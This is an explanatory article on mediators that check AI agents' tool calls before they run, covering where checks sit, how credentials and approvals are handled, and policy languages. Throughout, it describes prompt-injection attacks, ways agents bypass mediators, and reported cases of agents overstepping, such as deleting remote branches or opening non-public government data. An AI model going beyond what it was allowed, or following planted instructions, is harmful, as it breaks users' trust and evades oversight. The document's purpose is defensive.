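# Checking and approving AI agents' tool calls and data requests before they run

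## What does it mean to check an AI agent's tool call before it runs?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model proposes an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action. The model produces only text, including tool calls, which have a fixed format that the software reads as a request to run a program, such as one that searches a calendar or sends an email. Checking a tool call before it runs means putting another component, the mediator, between the request and its effect. The mediator tests each call against a policy, which is a set of rules or criteria that its operator has chosen, written in code or plain language. It then lets the call run, stops it, changes it or hands it to a person. Products and papers also use the names firewall, gateway and guardrail for similar components.

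Operating systems have long made a similar check whenever a program asks to open a file. An agent's requests are harder to check because nobody wrote them in advance. The model writes each one as it works, based on the user's words and whatever else it has read since.

### The agent loop and the tool call

Take a user who types: "Book me a taxi to my appointment on Thursday and tell my manager I'll be out that afternoon." The harness, which is the software around the model, sends the model this sentence together with a list of tools, giving each tool's name, a description and the arguments it accepts. The request leaves out where the appointment is, so the model's reply is a call to the calendar. As structured data, it looks like this:

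```
{
  "tool": "read_calendar",
  "arguments": { "date": "2026-10-15" }
}
```

The harness runs the calendar program with that date, adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model replies with ordinary text. Suppose the calendar returns an entry for 14:30 that reads "Chemotherapy, cycle 2, Dr Okafor, Riverside Cancer Hospital, 12 Mill Road". The whole entry is now part of the model's input when it writes its next calls.

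Three calls complete the task, and the mediator has different material before it at each.

| Call | Arguments | What the mediator can tell |
|---|---|---|
| `read_calendar` | Thursday's date | The agent wants to read the user's own data, for the day the user named. The entry itself comes back only after the call has run. |
| `book_taxi` | Pick-up address, 12 Mill Road, a time | An outside firm will learn where the user is going. It cannot drive there otherwise. |
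| `send_email` | The manager's address, a subject, a body | A message will leave the user's account for a person the user named. The body may contain anything the agent has read. |

The email is the difficult call to check. Its body might be "I'll be out on Thursday afternoon" or "I'll be out on Thursday afternoon for chemotherapy with Dr Okafor at Riverside Cancer Hospital." The user asked for a message to the manager, and both versions use the same tool and recipient, so a mediator that checks only the tool and recipient will pass both.

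Many tools run on servers owned by someone other than the harness's maker. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for reaching them. The harness requests a list of a server's tools, receives their names and descriptions, and sends calls in a common format. *AGENTAO* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026), which describes an open-source harness, points out that a protocol of this kind does not determine who authorises an action or what limits apply to it. MCP also creates a risk, because tool descriptions become part of the model's input, and a hostile server can hide instructions in them.

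### Why an agent makes a harmful call

Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons. The post is about a setting in which a second model approves a coding agent's actions in the user's place.

One is overeagerness, where the agent understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would allow. In a case that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a code base), and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. The taxi agent would be overeager if it also cancelled the user's other meetings that afternoon. Anthropic considers this kind hard to catch because the action looks like reasonable problem-solving and involves no hostile intent.

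In an honest mistake, by contrast, the agent misjudges what its action will affect, for instance by treating a shared resource as a test copy. This seems to have happened in another of Anthropic's cases, where a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the closest name, although it could have belonged to a colleague. The taxi agent might mistakenly write to the user's previous manager.

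Prompt injection requires an attacker, who plants instructions in a web page, file or email. When the agent reads them, they divert it from the user's task to the attacker's. The attack works because language models operate directly on text and have no formal way to separate instructions from data, as Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *AgentDojo*. Strangers can often send calendar invitations, for example, and an invitation for Thursday could include a line telling the agent to forward the user's recent emails to an outside address. The agent would read that line while doing what the user asked.

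The remaining reason is that the model may be misaligned, meaning it pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it was not seeing this in practice at the time, though it evaluates each model for misalignment before release.

Anthropic's remedy for all four causes is to block the action. Checking actions has an advantage over trying to read intentions, because the mediator can stop a harmful command without knowing what caused it. A command that deletes the wrong branches does the same damage whether it came from an attacker or an overeager agent.

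Over-sharing of data fits this scheme less well, and it doesn't require an attacker either. In Anthropic's nearest example, an agent tried to post a script to a public code-sharing site to get help with debugging, when the user might have considered the script confidential. Blocking that post is reasonable because the user never asked for it. But the user did want the chemotherapy email sent to the manager about that afternoon, and the only problem is a few extra words. Blocking the email would keep the diagnosis private, but the manager wouldn't get the information the user wanted to send.

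### Why a record made afterwards is not enough

Most systems that run agents keep a trace, a record of the instructions, tool calls and results of a run. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such records, distinguishes work that records what an agent did from work that uses the record to constrain the agent while it runs, and only the second kind can prevent an action.

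Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, a mediator for several common agent frameworks, illustrate the gap with a database. A user asks an agent to summarise customer feedback. Hidden instructions in the material lead the model to produce this call:

```
execute_sql("SELECT * FROM users; DROP TABLE audit_log; --")
```

The statement before the semicolon reads the whole table of users. The one after it deletes a table that, judging by its name, holds the audit log. Monitoring platforms can record the event, as Yuan and colleagues note, but only after the harness has attempted the action. By then the table may be gone. In June 2026 an OpenAI model under evaluation opened the Australian government's non-public Medicare statistics, and OpenAI learnt of it only in August, while reviewing training incidents (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public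 glare*, 2026).

Records still matter because they let people find the cause of a failure and give a mediator a history to check the next call against.

### The reference monitor

The requirements for such a component date from 1972, when James P. Anderson described the reference monitor in a study of computer security for the US Air Force. A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to reach data or other resources. Anderson set three requirements for it: it must be tamper-proof, every access must pass through it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely.

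Each of these requirements is a current problem for agents. An agent that can edit files may be able to edit the file that holds its own permissions, so Anthropic blocks changes to that file by default. Every access is also supposed to pass through the mediator, but Yuan and colleagues state that theirs does not cover calls made outside the client software it instruments, so an agent that finds another route to the database is not checked. A short set of written rules can meet Anderson's requirement that the mediator be small enough to examine fully, but a large language model acting as the mediator cannot, at least in his sense, because nobody can examine all the ways it might respond.

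Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described two design principles that apply directly to agents in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Complete mediation requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorized, so the mediator's approval of one email does not carry over to the next. Least privilege means that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job needs. The taxi agent has to read one day of the calendar, book one ride and send one message. It doesn't need to delete files, and without a delete tool it cannot delete anything, even if it follows a hidden instruction.

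Applying least privilege only to tools doesn't limit what data an agent sends through them. An agent with permission to email the manager can send an indiscreet message as easily as a discreet one. Blocking the indiscreet message requires applying least privilege to the data in the call as well.

### The decision and its outcomes

A mediator's decision is a function of four inputs:

decision = f(tool, arguments, state, policy)

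The tool and its arguments come from the call. The state is all the other information the mediator has at that moment, including what the user asked for, which calls have already run, what data they returned, and perhaps who is likely to read the message. The policy turns the tool, arguments and state into a verdict. An email to an outside address may be harmless if the agent has read only a weather forecast, but a leak if it has just opened a medical record. A mediator that keeps no state cannot distinguish these cases, because the call is identical in both.

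The function has four possible values.

- *Allow*: the harness runs the call as the agent wrote it.
- *Deny*: the call does not run. The mediator can return the reason to the agent, which may then try a safer way to the same end. Anthropic sets a limit on this: after three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the model and turns to the user.
- *Ask a person*: the call waits. In AEGIS the agent stays suspended while the software polls for a reviewer's answer every two seconds, for up to five minutes.
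- *Rewrite*: the call runs with different arguments, for example with the treatment and the doctor's name taken out of the email.

The mediator's miss rate is the share of harmful calls it lets through, and its false-block rate is the share of harmless calls it stops. Since most calls are harmless, even a small false-block rate can produce many interruptions. If an agent makes 10,000 calls and 10 of them are harmful, a mediator with a 1% false-block rate stops about 100 harmless calls, ten times the total number of harmful ones.

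A mediator may reach no verdict because it has crashed, the network has dropped, or the input is too long to inspect. It can then fail closed, which means denying the call or at least holding it, or fail open, which means letting the call run. Yuan and colleagues designed their software to fail closed when it cannot read all of a call's arguments. It searches nested arguments to a depth of 32 levels and extracts at most 10,000 pieces of text, and it marks the call as suspicious if anything lies beyond those limits. When they tested it with an attack buried 50 levels deep, the software never reached the harmful text, but it flagged the call because the arguments exceeded the depth limit.

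An operator might want the check to fail open so that work continues when the checking service is down. But an attacker could then get a call through by making it too long or complex to check. Failing closed is the better default for calls that send, delete or pay, since a delay is usually easier to repair than a sent email, but the choice hardly matters for a call that only looks up the weather forecast.

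### How AgentDojo measures attacks and completed work

Much of the evidence on whether mediators work comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark built by Debenedetti and colleagues at ETH Zurich and Invariant Labs. It simulates four settings (an office workspace with email and calendar, the chat service Slack, a travel agency and a bank), fills them with invented data, and gives an agent tools to read and change that data. The 2024 version has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or counting the day's appointments, and 27 injection tasks, which are attackers' goals such as sending a security code to an outside address. The benchmark puts the attacker's text where outsiders' text would normally appear, such as in an email or a web page. Pairing each user task with each injection task in the same setting gives 40×6 + 21×5 + 20×7 + 16×9 = 629 test cases.

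Each run is scored by ordinary code. Each user task has a function that inspects the agent's answer and compares the simulated data before and after the run, and each injection task has a function that checks for the attacker's result. For the taxi request, the first function might check for a booking to Mill Road, and the second for any email to the attacker's address. The researchers avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

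Three measures come out of this:

- benign utility: the share of user tasks that the agent solves when nobody is attacking;
- utility under attack: the share of test cases in which it solves the user's task with no adversarial side effects;
- targeted attack success rate: the share of test cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

These measures all describe whole runs, which may contain many calls, so none of them is the miss rate or the false-block rate. A mediator can miss one harmful call and still stop the attack by blocking the next. It can also block a harmless call, and the agent may still complete the task another way.

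The attack success rate means little on its own. A mediator that denied everything would reduce the rate to zero, but it would block nearly all useful work. A weak model can also have a low rate. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, possibly because weaker ones often failed to complete the attacker's task even when they tried to follow the injected instructions. The rate also leaves out partial successes. One injection task asks the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email out the user's personal information. Its success rate against GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, was 0%, though the agent often did one of the two.

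One defence in the 2024 tests is a form of least privilege. Before reading any outside data, the model picks the tools that the user's task requires, and the harness withholds the rest. With this filter, attacks against GPT-4o succeeded in 7.5% of cases. Without a defence, an injected message that correctly named the user and the model succeeded in 47.7% of cases. The filter works well largely because many of the user tasks only require reading data, while the attacks require writing or sending something. It gives no protection in the 17% of test cases where the tools for the user's task are also enough for the attack. The taxi request would be such a case if the attacker wanted an email sent.

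The benchmark has grown since and remains in use. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 task-and-attack pairs, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers in the same four settings. But the benchmark's attack measure only detects outcomes that meet an attacker's goal. An email that tells the manager about the chemotherapy meets no such goal, and a utility check that only required a message about Thursday afternoon would count the task as completed.

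## Where must the check sit so that every call passes through it?

A mediator can check only what reaches it. When the taxi agent emails the manager, the harness takes the call from the model, a gateway may forward it to an MCP server, and the server contacts the mail service. An operating system and a network carry each step. An operator can put the check at any of these points. Moving it closer to where the call takes effect leaves the agent fewer ways around the mediator, but gives the mediator less information about why the agent is making the call.

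### Five places to intercept a call

| Place | What a mediator there can inspect | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The user's request, the conversation so far, the tool's name and arguments | What a program does once the harness has started it |
| MCP proxy or gateway | The name and arguments of each call routed through it, and the reply | The conversation, unless the harness passes it on; calls that take another route |
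| Service called | The exact record or account a request would change | What the user asked for, and what the agent has read elsewhere |
| Operating system | Files opened, programs started, addresses contacted | The tool's name, the session and the purpose |
| Network | Destination and protocol, and the content if the mediator can decrypt it | The purpose, and anything that happens on the machine itself |

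*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can turn into an effect, such as a call to a remote tool server or a network connection that a program opens for itself, and counts how many of them several of these placements cover. On its own, a gateway in front of the harness covers one path, tool calls sent over HTTP, the protocol of the web. If the operator also routes tool servers on the agent's own machine through the gateway, it covers three. The harness's own permission checks cover five. A check in the kernel, the core of the operating system through which programs reach files and the network, could cover at least 13.

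Five of the paths bypass every arrangement that doesn't include a check in the kernel. Adding a gateway to the harness's checks therefore gives the operator more information about calls but doesn't close those five paths.

Most of this comes from analysis, since Toyoda and colleagues ran only four of the 15 paths. In each run, a script replayed 15 fixed actions through a harness while a separate sensor in the kernel recorded which took effect. With both harness permissions and a gateway on, all seven tool calls were checked, but the other eight actions, including file writes and direct network connections, took effect unchecked. ActPlane, the kernel-level product they tested, checked seven actions and missed eight, including all seven tool calls, because it inspects only the kernel events its developers chose to cover. The figure of 13 therefore describes what a check in the kernel could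 cover, and a particular product may cover far less. The figure also doesn't measure whether the mediator decides correctly.

Every request for a service's data ends at that service, whatever route it took, so a check placed there covers them all. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) rates instrumentation inside the service as rich in detail, but it is available only for services the organisation controls. An employer can add a check to its own mail server, but not to a taxi firm's booking system.

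Encryption limits what a check at the network can read. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a component that filters each agent's traffic by destination, protocol, domain-name context and, where needed, the identity in the encrypted connection. To read encrypted content as well, an operator has to install its own certificate on the agent's machine, as Beam's developers did. In *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock still recommends checks at both the harness and the network. If a fault in the harness lets a request through, the network's policy should then still apply to it.

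### One command, two checks

Suppose a coding agent proposes this line:

```
python3 run_tests.py && git push --force origin main
```

The command runs the project's tests and, if they pass, uploads the code to the team's shared copy. The `--force` flag tells git to replace the shared history even if that discards a colleague's work. A check on the command's text can catch this, because the text includes both the flag and the branch name. A monitor that records only files and connections would show git contacting the usual server, as it does for any upload.

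The tests are the opposite case, because the command's text names a script but doesn't show what the script will do. If somebody has planted code in the script that deletes a system file, the agent's command stays the same. The deletion still has to go through the operating system, where a mediator can refuse it. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) describes the same split for shell commands, between a guard on the call, which works with the command string, and a sandbox, which confines a running program and works with the files and the network boundary.

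### A check at the tool boundary

AEGIS, the mediator from the database example, sits between the model's reply and the tool. A developer adds one function call that patches the libraries the agent's software uses to communicate with the model. Yuan and colleagues support 14 agent frameworks this way. When a reply contains a tool call, the patched library holds it and sends the tool's name and arguments to a separate gateway program.

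The gateway first extracts all text from the arguments, within the limits on depth and number described earlier. It then compares the text with 22 patterns in seven categories, including database attacks, paths to sensitive files and personal data. It gives the content of the arguments more weight than the tool's name, so a harmless name cannot hide a dangerous command. Finally, the gateway checks the call against the operator's policies and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review.

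AEGIS blocked all 48 test attacks, which Yuan and colleagues compiled from known techniques. It also blocked six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all of them database queries with "or" conditions, which one of its patterns treats as a sign of attack. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, while a typical model reply takes a second or more.

The low delay is a useful result. The perfect score is less informative, because six of the seven attack categories are also categories of pattern that the check looks for, and Yuan and colleagues accept that new variants may get through. The patterns would also do little about the chemotherapy email, because they look for personal data with a recognisable format, such as card numbers and API keys, rather than a diagnosis in an ordinary sentence.

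Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source project in public preview as of April 2026, sits between the MCP client and the tool servers. It scans tool descriptions for hidden instructions before the model reads them, applies written rules to each call, and inspects the server's reply before the agent receives it. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) describes a tool exchange as crossing the boundary twice, as a call and as a response. A mediator could remove the word "chemotherapy" from the calendar entry in the response, so that the model could not repeat it to the manager.

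Microsoft measured less than a millisecond per policy check with typical rules. To make the case for the toolkit, it also tested an agent protected only by safety instructions in its prompt, and more than a quarter of the adversarial scenarios succeeded. That result doesn't show how well the toolkit performs. The toolkit judges each call separately and does not yet recognise a harmful sequence of permitted calls.

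### A check on system calls

In *AgentBouncer*, Joos and Pradel (2026) built an attack in which a tool called `validate_patch` correctly checks that a proposed code change is well formed, but also deletes a system file that holds group passwords. Neither the call nor the tool's output shows anything wrong, so a mediator at the tool boundary has no basis for blocking the call.

AgentBouncer checks system calls instead. These are the requests a program makes to the kernel when it wants to open a file, start another program or use the network. Linux can pause such a request and hand it to another program for a decision, so a deletion that AgentBouncer refuses never happens. AgentBouncer reduces each request to an operation, a resource and, for files, a mode of access. It then looks for an answer in this order:

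1. If the mediator has already decided an identical request during this run, it reuses the decision.
2. If a fixed profile covers the request, the profile decides. The default profile has 60 entries, all of them permissions, for things such as system programs and shared libraries.
3. If the mediator has extended an earlier approval to everything in the same folder or under the same web address, it allows the request.
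4. Otherwise a language model, the arbiter, decides.

The arbiter receives the user's task, the tool call, the agent's stated reason for it and the request itself. It does not receive tool outputs, where an attacker may have planted instructions. It judges whether the request is necessary for the task and whether it is safe. It refuses anything unsafe, however necessary, and allows anything that is safe and clearly necessary. Otherwise, the less necessary a request seems, the more certain the arbiter must be that it is safe. An agent may write a scratch file to try out an idea, for example, because the file is harmless even if it turns out to be useless. The decision can also depend on the task. An agent may edit the user's shell start-up file if the user asked for a change to the search path, but not if the user asked for a README update.

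A refused request fails with an ordinary permission error. Many tools can carry on after such an error, and the harness tells the agent what the arbiter refused. For network traffic, the kernel has only an address and a port, so AgentBouncer forces outgoing connections through a proxy, which decrypts web requests and gives the arbiter the full URL and body.

Joos and Pradel tested 340 attacks, each paired with a real software-repair task. The attacks combined 85 goals with four delivery methods: text added to the task, a malicious tool, a malicious script already on the machine, and a code repository with a hidden attack. They compared AgentBouncer with five other defences. AgentSpec applies fixed rules to the text of each call. Llama Guard is a safety classifier, which they ran on the opening prompt in one test and on every call in another. Drift compares calls with a plan made at the start,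 and AgentSentinel monitors system events and kills the process behind a harmful one.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks solved without an attack | Harmless calls that failed because of the defence, without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 71.5% | – |
| Llama Guard, prompt only | 84.1% | 75.3% | – |
| Drift | 83.5% | 67.1% | 1.0% |
| AgentSentinel | 33.8% | 76.5% | 2.5% |
| AgentSpec | 28.8% | 63.5% | 25.9% |
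| Llama Guard, every call | 11.5% | 1.2% | 71.6% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.6% | 72.9% | 0.25% |

Drift stopped none of the attacks that came through a tool, a planted script or a repository. Llama Guard on every call nearly matched AgentBouncer's attack rate, but only by refusing most of the agent's work. AgentSentinel also monitors actual effects, but it reacts after they occur, and in 24 attacks the full damage was done before the process ended. Joos and Pradel tested only one coding agent and had to adapt AgentSpec and Drift to its shell commands, so those two might do better in the settings they were built for.

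Most of the 36 attacks that beat AgentBouncer consisted of steps that are not clearly harmful on their own, such as reading a file that might be sensitive. In some cases the arbiter had information about which file a program was trying to change but not about what the program would write there.

AgentBouncer added 47 seconds and USD 0.0036 to an average task, which took 60 seconds without it. That delay may be acceptable for a coding agent that works unattended, but hardly for a user waiting for a taxi. The arbiter made only 7.8 of the 28,167 decisions in an average task, because shortcuts handled the rest. Joos and Pradel calculate that sending nearly all of the decisions to the arbiter would take about 25 hours and cost USD 13 per task. When they removed the arbiter and denied whatever the fixed profile did not cover, no attack succeeded, but the agent solved only 8.2% of its tasks.

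### Who should hold the credentials

To book the taxi, software must present a credential, such as a password or an API key, that proves it may use the user's account. If the agent's environment holds the credential, any program running there can contact the taxi firm directly, without going through the mediator. The agent can also give the credential away. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) identifies the basic flaw in the usual arrangement as letting the agent both use and reveal the same credential.

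The remedy is for the mediator to hold the key and make the authorised call itself. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes this arrangement in healthcare, where an audit had found keys in start-up scripts and in configuration files that every user of the machine could read. The new design keeps all the keys in a separate container beside the agent. The agent sends its request without a key. If the destination, size and rate are within limits, the container adds the key and forwards the request. An attacker who takes over the agent can still make requests through the container, but can't take the key and use it elsewhere.

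*aiAuthZ* (2026) ranks three ways to stop an agent from going around its gateway. The weakest is to scan the agent's configuration, which fails if the agent also has built-in tools that overlap with the gateway's. A stronger way is to make the gateway the only exit from the network. The strongest is to keep every secret on the gateway. The agent writes a named placeholder, and the gateway fills in the real key only after it has authorised the call. *Mandato* (2026) adds a safeguard at the tool servers, which accept connections only from the mediator's cryptographic identity.

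With these measures, the service rejects any call that bypasses the mediator, because the call lacks valid credentials. The measures don't block actions that need no credential, such as deleting a local file, so those still need a check in the operating system.

### Between the check and the execution

Suppose the mediator submits the email for approval at 10:00 and a person approves it at 10:04. In the meantime, the agent might have rewritten the body, or the hospital might have moved the appointment to Friday. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, in which the approval no longer fits the action by the time it runs.

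According to the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), *Mind the Gap* (2025) was the first study devoted to this problem in agents. It tested 66 tasks. Three defenses together cut the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8%: rewriting the user's prompt, monitoring for changes, and combining the check and the action in one tool.

Keeping the call itself from changing is easier. The design in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) saves the whole call when it asks for approval and later runs the saved copy. Silverlock has the harness freeze the complete request, including the recipient and any arguments that affect its scope, and execute that same request once it is authorised. He warns against relying on DPoP, a standard that ties an access token to a key, for this purpose, because its proof covers a request's method and web address but not the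 body, where the diagnosis would be.

An approval should also expire. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) issues a short-lived signed token for each approved call. In its banking example, an agent requesting a transfer declares an intent, such as paying a bill. A policy engine then checks seven conditions, including that the policy permits this intent and that the recipient doesn't come solely from untrusted text. If all seven hold, the engine signs a token that names the agent, session, action, resource and intent. The token lasts 30 seconds and allows one call. Just before forwarding the transfer, a gateway checks the token's signature, expiry time and remaining calls, and whether the action and resource match those in the token.

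However, the token does not list the arguments. The engine checks the recipient when it issues the token, but the gateway later compares only the action and resource. To limit an approval to one exact transfer, a mediator would also need to freeze the arguments, as Silverlock proposes, or put a cryptographic fingerprint of them in the token.

On AgentDojo, AgentCap cut the attack success rate from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with the newer GPT-5.4. When there was no attack, the share of tasks solved fell by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. Each figure comes from a single run, and the researchers wrote the policies while looking at the benchmark's user tasks, which few operators could do for real requests. The results reflect all the conditions together, so they don't show how much the expiring tokens contribute. Creating or verifying a token took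 less than a tenth of a millisecond.

Even if a call is fixed once it has been checked, the conditions around it can change before it runs. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) lets a checked call run at most once, within a set window, and only if no other tool call has run since the system recorded the state on which the check relied. This prevents interference from the agent's own calls, but not necessarily from other people. A check at the service can help with changes other people make. Under the *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), the server works out the impact of a high-risk action beforehand and takes a fingerprint of it. If the fingerprints don't match when the agent asks for automatic execution, the server returns a draft instead of acting.

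### Streams, sub-agents and programs that make their own calls

Some tools return their results in pieces, and a mediator that passes on each piece immediately may release a sensitive detail before detecting it. In Silverlock's design, the harness holds back a streamed reply until it has classified the content and any new restrictions are in force. If the classification is available in advance, the harness applies the restrictions before the stream starts. Models often produce tool calls piece by piece too, and the words "for chemotherapy" might come at the end of the email, so the harness has to collect the whole call before checking it.

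An agent can also hand part of its work to a sub-agent. Toyoda and colleagues conclude that the sub-agent's calls pass through the check only if it shares the first agent's route to its tools or inherits the same enforcement settings. In AgentCap, a sub-agent's token keeps the same action and resource as the first agent's token and allows no more calls or time. The gateway follows the chain of signatures back to the token that the policy engine issued. In controlled tests, it rejected all nine attempts to enlarge delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session.

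When an agent writes a program that makes calls, the harness handles only the call that starts the program. A gateway covers the program's later requests if it is the only way out of the network, and a mediator in the operating system can check its file operations as they happen. Neither is sure to cover work that continues after the agent has finished. Joos and Pradel give the example of code that an automated build system will run later, which may look safe when the agent writes it. Preventing harm at that stage requires a check in the build system.

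## How can written rules decide whether a call may run?

The simplest policy is a list of rules about tool names and arguments. Ordinary code checks each call against the list, so the same call always gets the same decision, and instructions hidden in a web page have no effect on the code. But somebody has to write the rules, and a rule can only test information that the mediator has.

### One rule and two emails

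Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, offers a mediator of this kind. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a gateway that intercepts each request from an agent to a tool and evaluates it against rules in Cedar, an open-source policy language. The service became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A Cedar rule for the taxi agent's email might look like this:

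```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"MailTarget___send_email",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"arn:...:gateway/office"
)
when {
  context.input.to == "manager@example.com"
};
```

The part in round brackets specifies who is asking (any logged-in user), the tool being called and the gateway the call passes through. The `when` part tests the call's arguments, which Cedar reads from `context.input`.

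Suppose the agent proposes an email to manager@example.com. Every part of the rule matches, so the gateway lets the call run. Then a line hidden in a calendar invitation leads the agent to propose an email to records@outside.example. The user, tool and gateway match again, but the recipient does not. No other rule permits the call, so Cedar denies it. This is called default deny. If the operator forgets to write a permit rule, the agent can't do some of the user's work, but the omission doesn't let a harmful call through.

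The rule doesn't check the body of the email, so it also permits the version that mentions chemotherapy. The operator could add a `forbid` rule for the same tool with the condition `context.input.body like "*chemotherapy*"`. That email would then match both a permit rule and a forbid rule, and in Cedar the forbid rule overrides the permit rule. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that the order of the rules makes no difference. In many network firewalls, however, the first matching rule applies, so reordering the rules can change the result. Although Cedar denies by default, AWS says forbid rules are useful because they still hold if somebody later adds a permit rule that is too broad. The new rule is easy to get around, though, because it wouldn't block an email that says "I'll be at the cancer hospital", which would reveal nearly as much to the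 manager.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a mediator from researchers at two University of California campuses, uses similar rules. Their conditions can compare numbers, check whether a value is in a list, or match a text pattern. Progent checks the forbid rules before the allow rules and blocks any call that matches neither. Each rule can also set whether a blocked call ends the run, goes to the user for a decision, or returns an error message to the agent, which can then try another way.

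AWS also offers a tool that drafts Cedar rules from plain English, checks them against the list of tools and their arguments, and warns about rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy.

### Rules that take earlier calls into account

A rule that checks each call separately cannot express "no external email after reading medical records", because the call to send the email can look the same whether or not the agent has opened a record. AWS notes that standard Cedar policies are stateless, meaning they are checked against only the current request. An operator using them therefore has to either ban or allow external email in all sessions.

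AWS built a second language, Dogwood, for rules of this kind. Every valid Cedar policy is also valid in Dogwood, but a Dogwood rule can also depend on what happened earlier in the session. In an example from AWS, the agent may transfer money only to an account whose balance it has looked up within the past hour. A forbid rule with a similar condition could block external email for an hour after the agent opens a medical record.

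Such a rule is only as reliable as the history it uses. According to InfoQ (2026), a software news site, the operator has to supply, among other things, authenticated events, trustworthy timestamps and a guarantee that one customer's history never reaches another customer. The operator also needs to decide how long to keep the history, because records of tool calls contain sensitive data. AWS released an open-source interpreter for Dogwood, but intends it for testing, not production.

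Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, a system from Google and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, go further and describe every permitted sequence of calls for a task. Their policies are regular expressions, the notation programmers use to describe patterns in text, but with tool calls in place of letters. A dot means "and then", a plus sign between two calls means "one or the other", a star means "any number of times", and two vertical bars mean "both, in any order". For the taxi request, a policy in this notation could be:

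```
( read_calendar(date="2026-10-15")@cal
  . book_taxi(address=PREDICATE(in_entry)) )
|| send_email(to="manager@example.com")
```

The mark `@cal` stores the calendar's reply under the name `cal`. The short Python function `in_entry` returns true if the proposed address appears in that reply. So the agent must read the calendar before it books the taxi, but it can send the email at any point.

Sapien compiles the policy into an automaton, a set of states with arrows between them. Each state stands for a point the task has reached, and each arrow is labeled with a tool call and its conditions. The taxi part has three points (nothing done, calendar read, taxi booked) and the email part has two, so the automaton has six states, one for each combination. When the agent proposes a call, Sapien checks whether it matches an arrow out of the current state. If it does, the call runs and the automaton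 moves to the state the arrow points to. Otherwise, Sapien denies the call and the state stays the same.

| Proposed call | Decision | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `read_calendar`, 15 October | Allow | Calendar read; `cal` holds the entry |
| `book_taxi`, 40 Harbour Street | Deny: the address is not in `cal` | Unchanged |
| `book_taxi`, 12 Mill Road | Allow | Taxi booked |
| `send_email` to an outside address | Deny: wrong recipient | Unchanged |
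| `send_email` to the manager | Allow | Both parts complete |
| `send_email` to the manager again | Deny: no arrow left | Unchanged |

The Cedar rule could not do what the last row shows, because it would permit any number of emails to the manager. The medical-records rule is also easy to express here, because the policy contains no path from the record to an external email.

Sometimes a call fits the policy in two ways. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to forward an invoice from the company Acme and answer a question from Bob, and that searches the inbox before each task. When the agent searches for "Bob", the policy doesn't determine which task the search is for. Sapien keeps both possibilities, each with its own stored results. After a second search, for "Acme", there are still two possibilities, with the results swapped between them. When the agent then forwards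 email number 9, only one possibility has the Acme invoice in the right place, and Sapien discards the other.

For other tasks, the calls the agent needs to make become clear only after it has started. If the user writes "Do the tasks on my TODO list at todo.io/bob", nobody can list the permitted calls until the agent has opened the page. Sapien's first policy therefore permits only fetching that page and leaves a hole to be filled in later. Once the page has arrived, a short function turns its text into an instruction, a language model writes a policy for that instruction, and Sapien inserts the new policy into the hole. If the two tasks on the list are to forward the Acme invoice to the accounts department and to send Alice a summary of some notes, the new policy permits one message of each kind, to those recipients.

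This lets text from the web shape the policy, which an attacker could exploit. Tiffany and colleagues reply that the user handed the choice of tasks to that page, as if the user had typed its contents into the request. That is a fair account of what the user asked for, but an attacker who can edit the list can add a task without needing a hidden instruction, so the protection is only as strong as the page's access controls.

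### Policies generated from the user's request

A company that runs a refund agent knows the agent's job and can write its rules in advance, but a general assistant has no fixed job. It should send money when the user asks it to "refund the person who sent me money last week", but the same payment would be theft if the user had asked only for a summary of the inbox. A fixed rule has to allow the payment in both cases or block it in both.

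Sapien uses a language model to write a new policy for each request. The model works from the user's words and the tools' documentation, and it finishes before the agent reads any email or web page, so text that an attacker plants in the inbox can't influence the policy. The documentation has to be trustworthy, however, because a hostile MCP server can hide instructions there too.

Progent also starts with a policy that a model writes from the request, but lets the model revise it as the agent learns more. For the taxi request, the first policy might allow the agent to read Thursday's calendar, book a taxi to any address and email the manager. Once the agent has read the calendar, the model can propose a stricter version that allows a taxi only to 12 Mill Road. By then the model has read outside text, so Progent does not trust the proposal. It passes the old and new policies to an SMT solver,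 a program that works out whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. If A(P) is the set of all calls that policy P allows, the solver checks whether

A(P_new) ⊆ A(P_old)

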